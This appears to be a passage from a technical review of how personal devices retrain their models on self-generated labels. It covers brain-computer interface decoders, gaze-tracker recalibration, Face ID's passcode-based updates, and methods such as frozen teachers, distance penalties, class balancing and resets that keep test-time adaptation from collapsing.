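If the second opinion comes from a copy of the decoder, multiplying the decoder's odds by themselves gives 5.4 to 1 in favour of "vary", or 84%. The label looks more certain only because the calculation counts the same evidence twice. Ordinary self-training also adds no outside evidence, so it depends heavily on the new data falling into clear groups.

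### A language model as proofreader

Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested a language model as the source of labels for more than a year. Their participant, T5, was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury and two implants of 96 electrodes each in the part of the brain that controls the hand. He tried to write by hand, and a decoder turned the activity into text. The signals change as electrodes move and neurons alter their behaviour, so such decoders often need daily recalibration. The researchers' method, CORP, recalibrates after every sentence:

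1. A neural network turns the brain activity into probabilities for 26 letters and five punctuation marks.
2. A small language model with a vocabulary of 130,000 words searches for likely sentences, and a larger one, GPT2-XL, ranks the best candidates.
3. The top sentence appears on the screen and becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The software trains the network to produce that sentence from that recording, mixing in recordings from earlier days. The training objective adds up the probabilities of every way to line up the letters with the signal, so nobody has to mark when each letter began.
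5. Training stops once the error on the training data falls below a set level, because going further would fit the network to the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.

An update took about 9 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds for T5 to write a sentence.

In 15 sessions over 403 days, T5 copied sentences from a screen, partly with a frozen decoder and partly with CORP. The word error rate was 26.51% with the frozen decoder and 6.16% with CORP. Both conditions used the same language models to produce the proofread text on the screen, so the improvement came from training the decoder on that text. T5 noticed the difference and preferred CORP.

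The researchers then replayed the recordings from days 28 to 228 to compare methods on the same sentences. The word error rate was 23.15% without recalibration, 3.68% with CORP and 2.05% when they trained on the true sentences. CORP's pseudo-labels therefore gave about 92% of the improvement that the true sentences gave. The comparison slightly favours CORP, because the researchers had tuned its settings on such recordings. A method that only realigns each day's signals with the first day's, without any labels, hardly helped, with an error rate of 23.03%. It had worked for moving a cursor, and Fan and colleagues suggest that handwriting involves more complex signals that are harder to realign.

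They also removed parts of CORP one at a time. The table shows the share of wrong characters in the network's output before any language model corrects it.

| Version | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 4.80% |
| No artificial noise added to the recordings | 5.87% |
| No replay of earlier recordings | 6.42% |
| Only the input layer for that day retrained | 7.00% |
| Raw output as pseudo-labels, no language model | 19.22% |

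Without the language model, the network trained on its own uncorrected output, and the error was four times as high. The other changes each raised the error by one to two points. Retraining only the input layer, which can shift, stretch and rotate the signals, came within about two points of the full method. With good labels, a small correction was therefore enough to handle most of the change in T5's signals. About ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

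To test how accurate the labels had to be, Fan and colleagues trained the network on the true sentences with a growing share of letters altered at random. The network's raw error rose almost in step with the label errors, but the error after proofreading rose much more slowly. A language model's mistakes are more harmful than random ones because it tends to replace the same unusual word with the same common one. If T5 often wrote to a friend called Jorn and the software changed the name to "John" each time, the network would learn to read his r as an h.

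During the tests, T5 copied sentences from a standard collection of English prose instead of writing personal messages. Such sentences suit a language model trained on ordinary text, so CORP may do worse on names, slang, passwords or a mixture of languages. The study also had only one participant.

### Sentences the user confirms

A language model can only estimate what someone meant to say, but the speaker knows. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an implant that turns attempted speech into text for a man in his 40s with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. He could use an eye tracker to mark a sentence as right or wrong, or to spell out a word the decoder had missed.

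Accuracy in free conversation was hard to measure because only the participant knew what he had meant to say. The researchers established the intended words for 925 of 1,189 early sentences (77.8%) by asking him, considering the context and examining the decoder's probabilities for each speech sound. Those probabilities are weak evidence that the decoder was right, because they are its own output. The word error rate for these sentences was 3.7%, which the researchers warn may be an overestimate. It was 2.5% in a session where he verified all 43 sentences.

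The same man later used the system at home without researchers present. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3,800 hours of use and 183,060 sentences over nearly two years. After each sentence he could correct the text, then rate it as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. The researchers asked him to choose "correct" only if every word was exactly what he had tried to say, including plurals.

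He rated 53.3% of the sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 12.9% himself and called 26.1% mostly correct. The researchers trained later decoders on sentences he had copied from a screen and on sentences from home use that he had confirmed. Rating a sentence takes little more than looking at a button, and he has his own reason to make corrections because they also fix the message he is sending. In the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) conclude that live communication increasingly depends on calibration, feedback and user control as well as accuracy.

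The decoder also adapts in the background during the day. Once it has five or six new sentences, the software adds a small correction for that day and starts fine-tuning the decoder on a mixture of new and older data. Each new sentence has a 67% chance of entering the training data and otherwise serves as a test. The software keeps an updated decoder only if it does better on the test sentences.

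This arrangement suits a user whose behaviour changes. At first the man produced sound when he tried to speak. Later he moved his face muscles silently, which tired him less and raised his speed from about 30 words per minute to more than 50. Card and colleagues credit the background calibration and the rating tools, among other features, with helping the system adapt to the change.

Word accuracy reached 99.2% on prompted sentences, and the share of home sentences rated correct rose over the months. It is unclear how much his ratings contributed, because the study had no frozen decoder for comparison and the researchers switched to a more accurate type of network on day 600.

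The confirmed sentences are also a selected sample, consisting mostly of the decoder's successes, whereas a fall detector that learns from its alerts collects mostly its own mistakes. The decoder learns less from a sentence it already got right than from a corrected one. He changed 12.7% of the words in the sentences he corrected, and those words provide much of the new information. About a third of all sentences never received an exact wording, and these contain the decoder's remaining mistakes. Long sentences are less likely to be entirely right, so the confirmed ones also tend to be short. The prompted sentences offset this selection bias to some extent, since their wording is known even when the decoder gets them wrong.

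### Where the wearer must be looking

Eye trackers have no text to proofread, but people usually look at what their hands are doing. Someone putting toothpaste on a brush has to look at the bristles. *GazeAgent* uses such moments to recalibrate the eye tracker in a pair of camera glasses:

1. A detector finds moments when the wearer's head and eyes are steady and one of their hands is in view. It measures how much the gaze estimate moves and ignores where it points, so a constant error doesn't affect it.
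2. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, receives camera frames from before, during and after the moment. It judges whether the action would probably fail unless the wearer looked straight at a small target. Inserting a plug qualifies, but reaching for a pillow doesn't.
3. If the action qualifies, the model draws a box around the target, for example the opening of the socket. The centre of the box becomes the pseudo-label.
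4. After four such targets, the software refits the six coefficients that correct the gaze estimate.

The researchers removed the gaze marker from every frame they gave to the vision-language model. Otherwise the model could have drawn the box around the marker, and the correction would have confirmed the tracker's error.

Ten people wore the glasses while doing scripted tasks such as connecting cables and filling a container to a marked line. In half of the recordings, they also adjusted the frame, jumped and jogged, and took the glasses off and put them back on. The researchers tested the current correction on each new group of four targets before adding that group to the fit. The table shows the median error in degrees.

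| Method | Undisturbed | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Population model, no calibration | 4.96 | 5.23 |
| Explicit calibration | 3.51 | 5.08 |
| *GazeAgent* | 2.61 | 2.84 |

After the glasses had moved, explicit calibration was hardly better than no calibration, and *GazeAgent* had a lower error than explicit calibration for nine of the ten people. But the gap of more than two degrees is between a calibration done before the disturbances and one that the software kept renewing. Someone who recalibrated after putting the glasses back on would presumably return to an error of about 3.5 degrees. The test also measured error against the same kind of target that the method learns from. If people tend to look slightly to one side of a socket's centre, *GazeAgent* learns that habit and scores better for it, whereas explicit calibration doesn't.

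Individual targets are imprecise. When five annotators marked the same targets, the median mark was 1.93 degrees from the point the other four agreed on. A correction based on one target was off by 1.89 degrees, and one based on eight was off by 0.78. If the errors were independent, averaging eight of them would divide the error by √8, to 0.67 degrees. The measured 0.78 is close to that, so most of the error differs from one target to the next and cancels out. This makes rough labels good enough for a correction with few parameters.

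Wrong targets are harder to average out. In the scripted study, 66 of the 852 events that the model accepted were false. If these were spread evenly, about 28% of the groups of four would contain at least one. The correction has three horizontal and three vertical coefficients, so it needs at least three targets, and with only four, a single wrong one can distort the whole correction. The software gives less weight to points that fit badly, but the researchers didn't test how many wrong targets it can tolerate.

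Suitable moments seem common in active households. In more than 7.5 hours of everyday recordings, all five annotators accepted 621 moments, or about 80 an hour, enough for an update every three minutes. The true rate is probably lower, because more than a quarter of these moments involved digital devices, mainly phone taps near the start and end of the recordings. Someone sitting through a lecture may produce no suitable moments. The vision-language model needs about 24 GB of memory, too much for a pair of glasses, so the researchers ran it offline.

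In a two-day trial with five people, *GazeAgent* also asked wearers to check uncertain predictions. It waited for a natural pause, then showed the wearer the picture and the box, and the wearer could confirm the target, move it or reject the event. Each person reviewed 24 events. The researchers used the answers, mixed with earlier examples as replay, to fit a small LoRA module for each person. The software put a new module into use only if it improved results on a separate set of that person's examples.

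The personal modules raised the model's macro-F1 for judging events from 74.8% to 88.7% and cut the median gaze error from 5.0 to 2.7 degrees. Accuracy on the original household recordings dropped by 1.3 points on average. The starting gaze error is surprisingly high, because the scripted study had achieved 2.84 degrees after disturbances without a personal module. With five and ten participants, chance may explain part of the difference. The scripted study's lower error may also depend on its tasks, which the researchers chose because they require precise looking. If so, the wearer's 24 answers made up for a weaker source of labels.

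### Taps, clicks and swipes

On a screen, the software already knows where every button is, so it doesn't need a vision-language model to find the target. In *GazeSwipe*, a technique for one-handed phone use, a cursor appears where the front camera estimates that the user is looking. The user drags it to the intended button with a thumb and lets go. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GazeSwipe*, treat the release point as the true gaze point and store its offset from the estimate. The next estimate becomes

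corrected gaze = estimate + Σ λᵢ hᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the offset from the ith earlier swipe, and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. The factor hᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the head's current direction and its direction during that swipe. It only mildly reduces the influence of swipes made in a different pose, since a 20-degree turn gives a factor of 0.94. The method does not change the network.

Fifteen people selected 64 targets with each method on a phone and on a tablet. Average error was highest without calibration, lower after explicit nine-point calibration, and lowest with the two versions of the swipe method. On the tablet, both swipe versions were significantly better than explicit calibration. On the phone, they were significantly better than no calibration, but not significantly better than explicit calibration. In a longer session with one participant, explicit calibration was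 more accurate at first, but the swipe method became more accurate as offsets accumulated and the participant's posture changed.

A coloured target showed the participants where to go, so the release points were nearly always correct. They would be less reliable in daily use. The cursor jumps to the nearest button, and a tap accepts that choice. If the user accepts the wrong button, the software stores it as the true gaze point, and the stored offset reinforces the estimate that caused the error.

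Labels from clicks also stop when the user stops clicking. WebGazer, a widely used browser-based eye tracker, recalibrates itself from mouse clicks. In *WebEyeTrack*, Davalos, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on recordings of 20-minute sessions in which people read and typed. Between the dot tests at the start and end, WebGazer's error rose 49%, from 7.79 cm to 11.62 cm. The error of their own tracker, which was calibrated only on the nine points of the first test, rose 20%, from 7.24 cm to 8.72 cm.

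The paper attributes WebGazer's larger increase to the lack of clicks during typing and to WebGazer not modelling head position. The tracker that handled head movement stayed more accurate without any updates than WebGazer did while learning from clicks. The two trackers also use different models, so the comparison doesn't show that click labels are useless. A fairer test would compare the same tracker with and without click calibration.

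When explicit targets provide exact labels, even a simple correction can reduce gaze error. *Drift Calibration in Geometric Eye Tracking Systems* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a head-mounted tracker on 12 people and found an average error of 1.53 degrees after standard calibration. It then fitted further corrections to 18 known points and tested them on 32 others. A correction that could only shift, rotate and rescale the estimates removed 25% of the error, and the best combination of classical methods removed 32%. A small network that combined seven corrections removed 37%, though it had trained on data from the same people. Most of the improvement therefore needs only a few parameters, which could be fitted from a few taps. Players in a gaze-controlled game scored higher when the remaining error was smaller, so differences of this size affect use.

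### A passcode as the label

Face ID uses the passcode as its second signal when it adds a new capture after a face narrowly fails to match. The passcode is evidence independent of the camera, but it shows only that the person knows the code.

A passcode can supply a wrong label when a relative knows it too. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) describes videos in which an iPhone at first rejected the second of two brothers, then began to accept him after he had entered the passcode several times following failed attempts. Cult of Mac carried a similar account from a man who used his brother's phone for a few hours, entering the passcode by hand, until it recognised him. These are users' reports about an early version, not controlled tests, but the result is what one would expect from Apple's description of the updates.

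Apple limits the damage in two ways. The phone adds data from a failed match only if it was a near miss, so a friend who looks nothing like the owner can't add his face, however often he enters the code. The phone also discards the added data after a limited number of matches, when the user stops matching against it, or when someone resets Face ID, so a brother would have to fail and enter the code again from time to time to keep his access. Apple doesn't list a passcode change among these events, so his face might still open the phone for a while after the owner changed the code. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* notes that Face ID also authorises payments and gives access to apps, so he could use those too.

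A false match can happen without anyone entering a passcode. MacRumors (2017) reported that a ten-year-old had unlocked his mother's phone with his face. Because nobody had entered the code, the article assumed that Face ID had never adjusted to his face and that the two looked too alike for it to tell them apart. That reasoning holds for the first unlock, but Face ID may also keep the new representation for a while after an ordinary match, so one false match could make the next one easier.

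### When both signals are wrong together

A second signal is less useful the more its mistakes coincide with the model's. Suppose the model and the second signal each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and the device trains only on moments when they agree. About 94% of the resulting labels are correct if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% are if they always make the same mistakes.

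| Second signal's error rate when the model is wrong | Moments when they agree | Correct labels among those moments |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 68% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 92% | 82.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 80.0% |

A second signal agrees with the model more often as the labels it supplies get worse, so a device that chose the signal with the highest agreement would choose the one that adds the least information.

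Two signals are most likely to share mistakes when they come from the same source. Repeating the measurement gave the brain-signal model described earlier poor protection against wrong labels, because some of its mistakes recurred. A language model is safer because its evidence comes from elsewhere, but it chooses among candidates that the decoder proposes. If the decoder gives the right word almost no probability, the language model can't restore it, and with a very inaccurate decoder it would produce fluent sentences that the user never intended. Fan and colleagues call this dependence on the pseudo-labels a limitation, though they expect regular use and better implants to keep the labels accurate.

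The way a system selects moments can also make one signal depend on the other. *GazeAgent* withholds the gaze position from the vision-language model, but it considers only moments when the gaze estimate is steady. Someone whose eye tracking is noisy will therefore get fewer corrections, although they probably need them most.

Before release, a developer can measure how much the second signal's errors overlap with the model's by counting, on correctly labelled examples, how often the signal is right when the model is wrong. If the model is 80% accurate, 250 examples contain about 50 of its mistakes. That is enough to tell a signal that corrects 80% of them from one that corrects 50%, but not reliably from one that corrects 70%.

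Disagreement between the signals also helps the device decide when to ask the user for a label. In the example above, the model is wrong in half of the moments when the signals disagree, compared with a fifth of all moments, so asking during a disagreement finds a mistake two and a half times as often as asking at random. But if the second signal repeats 80% of the model's mistakes, only the other 20% show up as disagreements. To find the repeated mistakes, the device has to ask about some moments when the signals agree.

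## How can the updates themselves be restrained?

A second signal is sometimes wrong, and many devices have none. A developer can still limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels by restraining the model's updates. Restraints can limit which parameters change, how far and how fast they change, which examples contribute, and how long the changes last. They also limit useful learning, because they apply to good and bad updates alike.

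*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) compares several restraints using two streams of damaged photographs. The short stream is a single pass through ImageNet-C. The long one has 7.5 million images, ten times as many, and each kind of damage fades into the next. The table gives the average error in per cent.

| Method | Restraint | Short stream | Long stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | no updates | 82.0 | 82.7 |
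| Renormalisation only | no training | 68.5 | 72.1 |
| Tent | few parameters | 84.4 | 98.6 |
| ETA | few parameters, filters | 56.2 | 98.9 |
| EATA | the same, plus a distance penalty | 58.2 | 64.6 |
| CoTTA | averaged teacher, random partial resets | 66.0 | 92.3 |
| RDumb | ETA with a full reset every 1,000 batches | 53.5 | 61.1 |

ETA had the second-lowest error on the short stream and was close to random guessing on the long one.

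### Changing few parameters

The scales and shifts that Tent adjusts make up only about 0.02% of the trainable parameters in ResNet18, a small image network (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022, *NOTE*). Updating them takes little computation and leaves most of what the model learned before release intact.

This restraint didn't stop Tent from failing on the long stream, because each scale affects a whole channel of the network. Doubling every class score, for example, raises a two-class prediction from 70% to 84% without changing the answer, so entropy can fall without the model learning anything. Press and colleagues reproduced the failure in a model with one normalisation layer and one linear layer. Depending on the noise in the data, that model either adapted and stayed accurate, or improved and then failed.

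The restriction also prevents some corrections. Rescaling can correct for a change in brightness, but it may not separate two gestures that the encoder has merged, as in the muscle-signal study where retraining the whole model worked best.

### A penalty on distance from the original model

A distance penalty lets parameters move but charges for the distance:

loss = adaptation loss + λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

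Here θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θ₀ᵢ is its original value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight Fᵢ estimates how much the model's output depends on that parameter. EATA uses such weights, while simpler versions set them all to 1.

Suppose one parameter has moved a distance d from its pre-trained value, and wrong pseudo-labels push it further with a force of 0.1 + d. The force grows with d because a worse model makes more wrong labels. A penalty of λd² pulls the parameter back with a force of 2λd. The forces balance at d = 0.1 when λ = 1 and at d = 0.5 when λ = 0.6. When λ is 0.5 or less, they never balance, and the parameter keeps moving away. The penalty also limits useful changes. If the user's data would ideally move the parameter by 1, and the loss grows with the square of the remaining distance, a λ of 1 stops it halfway.

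In the table, adding the penalty to ETA raised error by 2 points on the short stream and lowered it by 34 on the long one. But the right penalty strength depends on the network. When Press and colleagues switched to the larger ViT-B-16, EATA's error on the long stream was 61.5%, against 58.0% for the unchanged model, and a stronger penalty didn't help.

### A slowly averaged teacher

Many methods keep two copies of the model. The teacher produces the pseudo-labels, and the student trains on them. After each update, the teacher moves a small step towards the student:

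new teacher = (1 − α) × old teacher + α × student

One bad batch therefore hardly affects the next labels. After n updates, the original model's share of the teacher is (1 − α)ⁿ. The table converts this to days for a watch that makes 225 updates a day.

| Rate α | Teacher is halfway to a lasting change in the student | Original model's share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 updates (a third of a day) | 458 updates (2 days) |
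| 0.001 | 693 updates (3 days) | 4,603 updates (20 days) |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 updates (31 days) | 46,049 updates (205 days) |

The middle column applies equally to good and bad changes. With α = 0.0001, a month of mistakes moves the teacher only halfway to a wrong student, but if the user moves their watch to the other wrist, the teacher also takes a month to get halfway to a correct student.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) showed that averaging only postpones the failure. It compared an averaged teacher (α = 0.001) with one that never changes, using two ways of training the student. Consistency training makes the student agree with the teacher about altered copies of an image. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of two altered copies together and pushes those of different images apart. The table shows the student's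 error in per cent.

| Training and teacher | 15 kinds of damage, once | The same, 20 times | Long stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Consistency, averaged teacher | 72.7 | 92.1 | 98.4 |
| Consistency, frozen teacher | 71.2 | 68.7 | 72.8 |
| Contrastive, averaged teacher | 64.5 | 77.9 | 94.2 |
| Contrastive, frozen teacher | 64.6 | 63.1 | 68.2 |

After one pass, the two teachers look equally good. A student can surpass a frozen teacher because having to answer consistently on altered copies of an input teaches it something the teacher's labels don't contain. The frozen teacher's mistakes also can't compound, as with the frozen labeller in the wake-word system.

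Sójka and colleagues then put frozen teachers into four published methods and ran each on five long streams with two batch sizes, 40 tests in all. The adapted model ended at least one point worse than the unchanged model in 21 tests with the original averaged teachers, but in only three with frozen teachers. Freezing the teacher hurt CoTTA most. On one of the repeated streams, where CoTTA had been the best method, its error rose from 47.2% to 64.6%.

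However, frozen teachers mostly prevented harm rather than improving accuracy. With batches of 64, renormalisation alone, which trains nothing, had an average error of 53.6% over the five streams. The four methods with frozen teachers had 49.6%, 53.9%, 54.9% and 55.5%, so only one was clearly better.

### Restraints that tighten as the model moves

A fixed λ or α has to suit both the first day, when the model should learn quickly, and later, when it starts to go wrong. PeTTA, which Hoang and colleagues built after analysing the two-cluster collapse model, adjusts λ and α as it runs.

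It keeps a running average of the embeddings that receive each label, and compares it with the average for that class in the original training data. If D² is the squared distance between the two, measured in units of the class's normal spread, the divergence is

γ = 1 − exp(−D²)

PeTTA averages γ over the classes it has just predicted, then sets λ = γλ₀ and α = (1 − γ)α₀. In the main image tests, λ₀ was 10 and α₀ was 0.001.

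| D² | γ | Penalty λ | Teacher's rate α | Updates to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.00090 | 766 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 0.00037 | 1,884 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.00005 | about 13,900 |

A third restraint, the anchor loss, penalises differences between the model's class probabilities and those of the original model on the same image. It constrains the outputs directly, which is useful because two models whose parameters are equally far from the original's can behave very differently.

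Hoang and colleagues removed the parts in turn. The table gives the average error over 20 passes through the damaged images.

| Restraints | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 43.5 | 82.0 |
| Averaged teacher and balanced memory only | 42.6 | 93.4 |
| Plus a fixed distance penalty | 42.0 | 92.9 |
| Plus the anchor loss alone | 25.4 | 68.1 |
| Plus adaptive λ and α | 23.9 | 75.7 |
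| All of PeTTA | 22.8 | 60.5 |

The fixed penalty made almost no difference. Most of the effect came from the anchor loss, which, like the frozen teacher, depends on an unchanged copy of the original model. A device would also have to store the class averages from the training data.

On personal devices, γ rises both when the model drifts and when the user differs from the training group. Someone with an unusual gait could start with a high γ, so PeTTA would restrict the model's updates most for the people who need it to change.

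### Confidence filters

ETA and EATA skip images on which the model is unsure. With 1,000 classes, they use an image only if the entropy H of its prediction is below 0.4 × ln 1000 = 2.76 nats, and they weight it by exp(2.76 − H). An image with an entropy of 2.5 gets a weight of 1.3, and one with an entropy of 1 gets 5.8. A confident mistake with an entropy of 1 therefore passes the filter and counts more than four times as much as a prediction with an entropy of 2.5.

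Filters often let wrong predictions through. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a case on PACS in which a method adapted on 28% of the images and the model had predicted only 15% correctly. If the 15% is a share of all the images, the model was wrong on nearly half of those that passed the filter.

Filters also become less reliable over time because the updates inflate the model's confidence, an effect that *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes in Tent. In *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025), a filter based on the adapting model's confidence sorted images accurately for the first 300 batches, but then errors built up. The confidence of an averaged copy of the model stayed useful for longer.

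ETA's other filter skips images whose predicted probabilities resemble the average of past predictions, which keeps common classes from dominating. Press and colleagues accepted an image only if the cosine similarity was below 0.05. That threshold suits 1,000 classes, where a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√1000 = 0.03 to an even average. For a watch that recognises nine activities, the same calculation gives 0.33, so the filter would reject every window unless the developer raised the threshold.

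### Replay and class-balanced memory

When a device has no correctly labelled examples to replay, it can store examples from the stream along with their predicted classes. Gong and colleagues designed NOTE's memory for data in which one class follows itself for a long time. It holds 64 examples and follows these rules:

1. While there is room, it stores every new example.
2. When it is full and the new example's predicted class isn't the largest in memory, the new example replaces a random one from the largest class.
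3. Otherwise, the new example replaces a random one of its own class with probability m/n, where m is how many of that class the memory holds and n is how many have appeared so far.

Suppose the memory holds eight examples of each of eight activities, and the wearer then rests for four hours. Those hours produce 3,600 four-second windows, but the memory still holds only eight examples of resting. Without the memory, every batch during those hours would contain only rest.

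Gong and colleagues tested Tent on damaged images in ten classes. Its error was 18.8% when they shuffled the images and 76.4% when images of the same class came in runs, compared with 42.3% for the unchanged model. NOTE, which also changes the network's normalisation, had errors of 20.1% on the shuffled images and 21.1% on the runs.

The memory balances examples by predicted class, so if the model mistakes climbing stairs for walking, the stair-climbing examples go into the walking quota. Old examples can also linger. After 3,600 resting windows, a new one has only a 1 in 450 chance of entering, so if the strap slips that evening, the stored resting examples will hardly change.

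### Controlling how often each class serves as a pseudo-label

SCALAR, the method in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, balances the labels instead of the examples. It keeps the model's last 1,024 predictions in a queue and adjusts them until each class has the same total probability. For two classes and a queue of four, the adjustment looks like this:

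| Window | Probability of rest, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Total | 2.80 | 2.00 |

The software scales each column of probabilities so that its total matches the target, rescales each row to add up to 1, and repeats both steps a few times. The order of the windows stays the same, but window 3 changes from rest to walking. The model then trains on an equal mixture of its usual objective and the adjusted labels. For 1,000 classes, this added 10 MB of memory and no measurable time.

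The researchers tested SCALAR on streams of damaged images in which a few classes dominated. The table shows the average error in per cent.

| Method and update speed | Without SCALAR | With SCALAR |
|---|---|---|
| EATA, normal | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| EATA, fast | 77.0 | 57.0 |
| Averaged teacher, slow | 47.5 | 49.1 |
| Averaged teacher, medium | 48.3 | 42.9 |
| Averaged teacher, fast | 86.8 | 48.1 |

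None of eight fast EATA runs collapsed with SCALAR, compared with the four of eight mentioned earlier. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 13, but no run with SCALAR collapsed in the other tests either. Without SCALAR, the averaged teacher collapsed in two of three fast runs, and on a stream without the imbalance, Tent collapsed in all three runs at both medium and high speed. The researchers switched off EATA's distance penalty throughout, so they compared SCALAR with a weakened version of EATA.

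SCALAR also cut the averaged teacher's calibration error under fast updates from 0.73 (the 73-point gap mentioned earlier) to 0.07. Two of the three runs behind the 0.73 had collapsed, so that figure mainly reflects how confident a collapsed model is.

Slowing the updates prevented most of the damage even without SCALAR. With slow updates, the averaged teacher had an error of 47.5%, about the same as SCALAR with fast updates. SCALAR was most useful at medium speed, where it made learning safe enough to reach an error of 42.9%.

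Classes are usually not equally common, and the harm from assuming that they are depends on the situation. When only 50 of the 1,000 classes ever appeared, EATA with cautious updates specialised in those classes, and its error fell from 51.2% to 44.2% over five passes. With SCALAR, which targets equal shares, it reached only 48.7%. Giving SCALAR the true shares lowered this to 42.6%, but on a user's device the true shares, such as how much the owner will walk or sit next week, are unknown.

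### Going back to the original model

RDumb resets every parameter to its original value every 1,000 batches. It matched or beat every more elaborate method that Press and colleagues tested with their standard network. Resetting works because the model learns faster than it drifts. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches of a new kind of damage, then lost accuracy more slowly than it had gained it. The interval between resets had to be long enough to make up for the accuracy lost while relearning, but its exact length mattered little. On test streams used for tuning, the error was 57.9% with resets every 125 batches, 53.3% with resets every 1,000 and 53.6% with resets every 2,000.

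Later work has partly superseded this result. Hoang and colleagues reported that PeTTA beat resets on the long stream, with an error of 64% against 75%. But they describe resetting after every 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues reset after every 1,000 batches of 64. If that description is literal, the model had little time to learn before each reset. In the 2026 comparison by Sójka and colleagues, with batches of 64, resets had the lowest average error of any method, 46.7% against 53.4% for PeTTA. With batches of ten, resets and PeTTA were level, and one of the frozen-teacher methods did best.

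Resets themselves have also improved. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when the model seems close to collapse, and only as much of it as seems necessary. For each batch, their method averages the class scores, turns them into probabilities p and computes

C = Σ p ln p

C is the negative entropy of the predictions. For nine activities, it ranges from −2.20, when the predictions are spread evenly across them, to 0, when all the predictions are the same activity. Whenever C rises above its running average, some layers are reset to their original values. The further C is above the average, the more layers are reset, starting from the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first. A penalty then pulls important parameters back towards an average of their earlier adapted values, which recovers some of what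 the reset erased.

The next table shows the error in per cent on three versions of the long stream, with ETA as the underlying method.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 66.1 | 83.1 | 98.7 |
| Full reset every 1,000 batches | 50.5 | 60.6 | 90.2 |
| Adaptive partial reset | 48.8 | 58.1 | 82.9 |

Partial resets helped most when the same conditions recurred. Lim and colleagues repeated four kinds of damage 20 times, testing resets on top of ROID, a method that keeps blending the original weights into the current ones. With full resets, the error was 64.4% in the first round and 64.3% in the twentieth. With partial resets, it fell from 64.3% to 57.0%.

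Fixed reset intervals also suited the benchmark because its conditions changed on a regular schedule. When Lim and colleagues randomised the length of each condition on the hard stream, periodic resets raised ROID's error slightly, from 83.5% to 84.0%, while adaptive resets lowered it to 78.4%. *RDumb++* also replaces fixed intervals, using detectors that identify changes in the predictions.

### From damaged photographs to one person's day

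Data from home cameras and watches differ from these streams in ways that affect every restraint. Most of the image tests shuffle the classes, so a batch of 64 images contains dozens of them. A batch of 64 four-second windows from a watch covers about four minutes and usually contains one activity, so renormalisation removes the signal that identifies the activity. SCALAR's queue of 1,024 predictions covers 68 minutes, so an evening on the sofa fills it, and the method would relabel some of the sitting as walking and climbing stairs. A developer could lengthen the queue to a full day, which for nine activities needs only about half a megabyte. The reset trigger of Lim and colleagues has a similar problem, because an evening of rest also concentrates the predictions in a few classes. They argue that unnecessary resets do little harm, and in one of their tests a more sensitive trigger improved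 accuracy, but that test used images.

*Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition* (Zhou, Xie and Jie, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for wearable sensors. The study used two collections of motion recordings from everyday life and kept the windows in chronological order. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent, averaged over six people per collection.

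| Method | Restraints | HARTH | CAPTURE-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | no updates | 66.9 | 41.4 |
| Tent | few parameters | 68.5 | 41.3 |
| SAR | filter, reset when confidence becomes extreme | 60.1 | 28.8 |
| NOTE | balanced memory, few parameters | 55.7 | 37.8 |
| RoTTA | balanced memory, averaged teacher | 67.0 | 40.9 |
| SIGHT | no training of the network | 76.7 | 48.8 |

SAR and NOTE, both designed to be stable, did worse than not adapting the model at all. RoTTA's restraints kept the model from getting worse, but also from learning anything useful.

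Zhou and colleagues' method, SIGHT, makes use of long runs of the same activity. It assumes that the wearer is still doing what they were doing a moment ago, and compares each new embedding with the one predicted on that assumption. If the two differ a lot, it shifts its activity prediction towards the activities that lie in the direction of the change. It also keeps a running record of how common each activity is.

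SIGHT adapts its activity prototypes, but at every window it pulls each one 1% of the way back to its original position. Without fresh examples, a prototype loses half of its adaptation after 69 windows, which is under 12 minutes on CAPTURE-24. SIGHT still scored 74.9 and 46.5 without prototype updates, so most of the gain came from using the sequence better, and little from adapting to the person.

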